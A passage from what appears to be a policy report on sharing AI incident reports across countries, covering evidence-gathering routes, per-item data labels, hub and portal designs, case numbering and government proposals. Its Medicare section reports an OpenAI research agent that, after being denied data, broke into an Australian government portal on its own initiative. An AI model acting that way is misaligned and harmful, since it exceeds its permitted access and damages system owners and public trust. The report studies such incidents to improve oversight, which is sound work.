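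A record meant for several countries should therefore include the hash, a qualified timestamp and a signed description of the logging system.

### Formal routes for obtaining evidence

A regulator may receive a log from another country for safety purposes and promise not to use it for anything else. A prosecutor who then wants the log may have to request it again through a formal route, even though the file is already in the country. The second request gives the sending country a chance to check how the log will be used and makes a challenge in court less likely to succeed.

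| Route | Who can use it | What it provides | Speed and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Criminal authorities, usually through justice ministries | Most kinds of evidence, subject to the treaty and the other country's law | Often many months |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Criminal authorities in participating EU countries | User details, traffic data and content, directly from a service provider | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency; in application since 18 August 2026 |
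| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Criminal authorities in countries that have ratified it | User details directly from a provider, traffic data through the other government, and faster help in emergencies | Needs five ratifications to enter into force |
| Hague Evidence Convention | Courts in civil and commercial cases | Documents and testimony | Often slow; many countries restrict requests for documents before trial |

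Mutual legal assistance is the traditional way to get evidence from another country. A prosecutor sends a request to their justice ministry, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad. The counterpart may need a court order before it can collect the evidence. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. By then, a company that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted them. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets a country ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares the full request. Prosecutors whose country has joined should use this option immediately.

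The e-Evidence Regulation removes most of these steps within the EU. A German prosecutor can send an order straight to a provider's representative in Ireland. For the content of conversations, a judge has to approve the order, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Negligently injuring someone qualifies in Germany, where the maximum is exactly three years. DoseHelp may not count as a service provider, because the regulation covers communication services and services for which storing data is a defining feature. A cloud company that hosts DoseHelp's logs would more clearly qualify.

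The Second Protocol would extend direct requests beyond Europe, but mainly for basic details about who holds an account. Those details would add little in the overdose case, where the user's identity is already known. The protocol has been open for signature since May 2022, but it is unclear whether enough countries have ratified it for it to take effect.

Most of these routes serve criminal investigations, although most AI incidents will not be crimes. In a civil case, the family can use the Hague convention or ask a US federal court directly under Section 1782, a statute that lets the court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding. A safety investigator who wants to learn why M-7 fails has no comparable power abroad and depends on agreements such as those under Article 78. Under the GDPR, an order from a foreign court is not by itself a valid reason to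 send personal data out of the EU, so a company can be penalized in one country for refusing and in another for complying.

### What labels can do and what needs a law

A schema can record the answers to many of these questions so the next official does not have to work them out again. The DoseHelp record might have labels like these, assuming the two countries have the necessary agreements.

| Evidence | Sensitivity | Legal basis for sending | Permitted use | Custody |
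|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about M-7 | None | Authorities' freedom to issue warnings | Any, including publication | DoseHelp's regulator |
| Conversation log | Health data | Arrangement between authorities under the GDPR | Finding the cause; ask before using it for enforcement | Original at DoseHelp, copy at the ministry |
| System prompt | Trade secret | Confidentiality arrangement under Article 78 | Named investigators only | Original at DoseHelp, no copies |
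| Developer's account of the error | Confidential report | Developer's consent | Preventing similar errors | Original with the developer, copy at the ministry |

The labels have to apply to each item separately. A single "confidential" stamp on the whole file would also hold back the warning, which other countries need first. Each label should also name the law it is based on and the date when it expires or is due for review.

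Cybersecurity teams already do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, which marks information with one of four labels, from red (only for the people who receive it) to clear (no limit on sharing). The protocol has no legal force, but teams mostly respect it because a team that leaks will stop receiving information. The same approach should work fairly well between AI authorities that deal with each other regularly. It offers weaker protection against a family's lawyer or a newspaper, because neither has agreed to follow it.

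If a court in the child's country orders the ministry to hand over the developer's account, a label limiting the account's use to prevention will not stop the order. Only a statute or treaty that the court recognises can do that. A schema also cannot create a legal ground for sending health data, compel a developer to answer or turn a promise of leniency into immunity. Before anything arrives, the ministry can tell DoseHelp's regulator which of the ministry's own country's laws could override the labels. The regulator might then send less, but it and the developer would know about the exception in advance instead of learning of it from a court judgment.

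## How reports could pass between countries

Labeling a record is useful only if the record reaches someone who can act on it. In September 2026, OpenAI emailed an Australian agency to say that one of OpenAI's models had got into a government website. The prime minister's office only heard about it nine days later.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards its public models usually have, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence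 of access to patients' records.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach while reviewing past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can send cybersecurity tips |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check |
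| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

*OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the Guardian's reporting on the contacts with the signals agency and OpenAI. It counts 84 days from breach to notification, but it starts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, and ends on the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days in either country's time. A shared format should require a time zone to prevent such errors.

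Roughly 92 days passed before the prime minister's office knew of the breach: 54 before OpenAI documented it, another 29 before OpenAI sent the email, and nine more inside the Australian government. A deadline would have saved the most time. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of detection, OpenAI would have had to write by about 15 August. A named recipient would have helped too, because the email sat unread for almost 36 hours even though Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre.

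The lack of a common format probably delayed the response by several more days. The email described a "security vulnerability", and staff set about confirming that the flaw was real. That is a sensible response to a tip about a bug, but it is too slow when a foreign company's agent has already exploited the bug. A field for uninstructed action by an AI system might have prompted someone to call the coordinator. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the models had accessed sites belonging to four agencies in all. A common case number could have helped those agencies see that they were dealing with one event. A common format would not have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on OpenAI's monitoring.

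The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, calls the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that officials' uncertainty about whether this incident was new delayed the wider response.

Australia accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The government will consider compulsory AI safety reporting with deadlines, and explore legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister promised a new AI regulator and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. No reporting duty exists yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on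 Cyber Risks* (2026). *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, by the journalist cmwlsn (2026), reports that a duty to report "rogue AI" incidents was already among Australia's proposed national rules on 18 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about a day later.

### A shared form, a hub or a portal

Countries could connect their reporting systems by adopting the same form, by translating their own forms through a common format (a hub), or by having companies file through a single portal that forwards each report.

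| | Shared form | Translation hub | Forwarding portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each country changes | Its form, and perhaps its law | Nothing in its form, but it maintains two crosswalks | Its rules on where companies file |
| Who sends the report abroad | The company or an authority | An authority | The portal's operator |
| Closest precedent | FIRE, if authorities adopt it fully | FIRE, if banks only map other forms to it | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act platform |
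| Effect in the Medicare case | OpenAI knows what to write but not where to send it | The same, once some authority has the report | A named office receives it and has to acknowledge it |
| Main weakness | Every change needs everyone's agreement | Translation can lose detail twice | A leak or failure affects every member |

The main argument for a hub is that it reduces the number of crosswalks needed to connect many national formats. Each direction needs its own crosswalk, because converting Australia's form to Japan's loses different information than converting Japan's to Australia's. Connecting *n* formats directly therefore takes *n*(*n* − 1) crosswalks. With a hub, each format needs one crosswalk to the hub and one from it, for a total of 2*n*.

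| National formats | Direct crosswalks | Through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 |

A hub is therefore a waste of effort for two countries and makes no difference for three. It saves the most work when forms change, as AI incident forms probably will often. If one of ten countries revises its form, officials have to check 18 crosswalks without a hub, or two with one.

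Using a hub saves work but loses some accuracy. Suppose two countries record discrimination and privacy violations separately, but the hub has only one category for violations of rights. Reports sent through the hub would lose the distinction, which a direct crosswalk would preserve. The hub's categories should therefore be at least as fine as those in the more detailed national forms. Where that is impractical, the sender can attach its original entry and name the list it came from.

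The hub can be a published schema rather than an organisation that stores reports. Each authority would run its own translation software. This makes it the easiest of these designs to start with, but it would not have got OpenAI's email read any sooner. Countries would also need a directory of contacts and a rule that recipients acknowledge each report, so that a sender who hears nothing knows to telephone. They could add a portal later, once they trust one another enough to share it.

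### Case numbers, corrections and languages

The first authority to receive a report could give it an international case number, which every later report about the event would include. When two authorities issue numbers before realising that they have the same case, they should keep one as the main number and list the other as an alias, so that a third country holding either number can still find the case.

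A number also has to refer to something definite. In the DoseHelp case, the unit error in M-7 could have one number and the child's overdose another, with a link between them. If investigators later conclude that a misread measuring spoon caused the overdose, they can remove the link without closing the file on the model.

Reports change as investigations proceed, so each version needs a number and a short note on what is new. An authority that holds versions 2 and 4 can then tell that it missed version 3. The sender has to keep a list of recipients so that corrections reach all of them and none is left with an outdated version. A withdrawn report should stay on record with a changed status and a reason, such as "duplicate" or "no AI system involved". Withdrawals based on a legal threshold need particular care. If DoseHelp's regulator withdraws a report because the event fell below its own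 threshold, the health ministry may still want to count it.

Free text is risky to translate. A German log might give the dose as "1.800 mg", meaning 1,800 mg. An English reader could read it as less than 2 mg and conclude that the app had recommended too little. The original text should always accompany the translation, and the record should state whether a person or a machine translated it.

Some recipients should see only part of a report. All members could receive a short alert with the case number, the system, the fault and a contact. Authorities with a suitable confidentiality arrangement would get the full report. Logs and prompts could stay with whoever holds them until another authority asks for them, which would leave less for an attacker to steal from a central store. The sender could delay an alert that would expose an unfixed flaw, as the EU's cybersecurity platform allows.

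### What governments have proposed

Several groups of governments now want to share incident reports, but none has agreed on how to do it.

| Proposal | What it would do about incidents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Governments share reports of serious safety incidents | Political statement, open to more signatories |
| Singapore's pilot, 28 October | Volunteers agree on categories and details to record, then test ways to exchange reports | Proposed, with no launch announced |
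| Paris declaration, 9 November | Treats results on incident reporting as urgent | Political statement, open to more signatories |
| US federal channels | Developers tell federal agencies about control incidents and near misses | Voluntary guidance since October |
| OECD common reporting framework | Supplies the fields of a report | Published in 2025, with uncertain national use |

The leaders of Norway and Finland made the September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The UN has had a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI since 2025, but it set up neither to receive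 incident reports.

Singapore's proposal is the most practical of these. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made it at an online leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway hosted on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). In the pilot, participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each one. They would then test secure ways to collect and exchange reports before deciding whether a wider arrangement could work. Finland and Norway announced follow-up talks among experts from interested countries, but gave no timetable and did not mention accepting the pilot.

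Twelve days later, six governments and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris. According to Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a shared public repository. President Macron said that participants also backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, as Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks force. That criticism seems fair, since signatories face no stated penalty for doing nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not. Companies that keep their promise to report could therefore get information to countries that have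 no agreement with the US government.

The American reporting process is domestic. Under the October guidance, developers can tell federal agencies about control incidents, and Anthropic informed the White House and the agencies concerned about its model's visa applications. It is unclear when the agencies would tell a foreign government about a report. They would probably tell Australia, whose signals agency already works closely with its American counterparts, but Kenya might learn of an incident only from the press.

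### Who reports, who receives and who pays

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems and identified seven dimensions that a designer has to decide on. These are a useful checklist for Singapore's pilot, whose details here come from EconoTimes.

| Dimension | Singapore's proposal |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learn from failures and improve safety standards |
| Who submits and who receives | Governments, businesses and other users submit; the recipient is still open |
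| Type of incident | Serious failures of AI systems |
| How far the risk has materialised | Includes cases without harm |
| Enforcement | None, since participation is voluntary |
| Anonymity of reporters | Still open, though the exchange should respect security and commercial secrets |
| Action after a report | Still open |

Including users, such as the hospital in the DoseHelp case, is a good choice because they see harms that developers miss. Developers need to take part as well, preferably under a legal duty. The victim of the Medicare breach learned of it only from OpenAI, so an exchange that relied on users alone would have missed it.

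A report should go to whoever has to act on it. Services Australia had to repair a server, so OpenAI was right to contact Australia directly, although it chose the wrong address and waited too long. Sending such a notice through the developer's own government would delay it and give that government a chance to withhold it. The developer's home authority should get a copy at the same time, because it is the one that can order changes at the company. A report about a harmful product like DoseHelp should go first to the authority in the country where the injury happened, which would then alert the others.

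A receiving office must also be able to act on a report. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems run by regulators from those run by other agencies. A neutral office like NASA's may receive more reports, but it cannot order DoseHelp to switch off its dosing answers, so it would have to pass urgent warnings to the regulator.

Funding may well decide whether an exchange lasts, though it is not one of the seven dimensions. NASA's confidential reporting system costs around $3 million a year. If an international AI office cost the same and 20 governments split the bill equally, each would pay $150,000 a year, which is trivial for Germany but less so for Moldova. Richer members could pay more, or developers could pay fees, as drug companies do for MedDRA. Each country would probably spend more on its own staff, who need to be able to read an alert at any hour and know whom to contact.

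### When one report satisfies two laws

Developers would like an incident report filed in one place to count everywhere. California's SB 53 allows a limited version of this. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose standards for incident reporting are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, meeting that standard counts as complying with California's reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates California's law.

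Under this arrangement, the state keeps its power to punish but may lose the information. The federal standard does not have to require a report to California, so a developer could comply with SB 53 without reporting to the state's office.

Equivalence is also hard to establish. California could in principle consider the October guidance, since it is a federal guidance document, but it would probably fail the test. It has no binding deadline, while SB 53 allows 15 days at most, and it covers a different set of events. If criminals stole a model's weights and people died as a result, California would require a report, but the theft might not be a control incident under the guidance because the thieves were human.

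The EU applies a similar rule between its own laws. Where an AI system is itself a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover injuries. If DoseHelp were a device, its provider would report the overdose to the device authorities. That avoids double reporting, but an AI regulator looking for patterns in language models would have to ask them for the file.

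Neither rule covers a report to a foreign country. A state that wanted to go further could accept a foreign filing on these conditions:

- the foreign law covers the event in question, even if its general definition differs
- a copy arrives within the accepting state's own deadline
- the company adds any compulsory facts that the foreign form leaves out
- the accepting state can still ask questions and investigate

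Under such a rule, Australia could let OpenAI satisfy a future reporting duty by sending a copy of its notice to the EU's AI Office. This would save the company some paperwork, and Australia would lose nothing important. A looser rule that excused the company if it had reported to any other authority would encourage developers to file with whichever one asked the fewest questions.

### Getting countries and users to take part

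Countries want warnings from abroad, but some are reluctant to send their own. A government with a large AI developer in its country may fear that a report will embarrass the company or help its competitors. One remedy is to send detailed records only to countries that share their own. Basic warnings should still go to every country, because those with few AI companies have little to contribute but their patients can still be harmed if an AI system recommends the wrong dose.

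Reports would be hardest to pass between rival states. Neither the United States nor China appears on the published list of signatories to the September call, although both have leading developers. They are unlikely to exchange logs, but they might agree to warn each other when an agent from one country gets into systems in the other, partly so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. As a precedent, the Soviet Union and the United States both signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a state to tell countries that may be affected what happened, where and when, but lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI version would presumably need a similar exception for military systems, and it would depend on governments admitting incidents they might prefer to deny.

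Countries without an AI regulator can take part if they have an office that responds to reports, which could be an existing cybersecurity team or health ministry. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations already require each participating country to name a focal point that can be reached at any time about disease outbreaks. A small country could name a similar contact for AI and ask a neighbour or an international office for technical help. Australia also had no dedicated AI regulator in September, and a staffed contact number would have helped it more than a new law with no one assigned to take reports.

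Open models are different because anyone can download one and run it without the developer seeing the results. If DoseHelp had used its own copy of an open M-7, only DoseHelp would have had the logs, and M-7's developer could not have detected the unit error or repaired that copy. DoseHelp would therefore have to be responsible for reporting. If a criminal ran the model instead, the first report would come from a victim who might not know which model was involved, so reports have to allow "unknown" as the model.

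Warnings also have to reach everyone who runs a copy of the model. Platforms that distribute open models could post warnings on the model's page and notify users with accounts who have downloaded it. A hash of the weights would identify exact copies, but even slight retraining changes the hash, so download pages would also have to show which model each version is based on. Someone who has saved a copy on a private server and never checks the page may still miss the warning.
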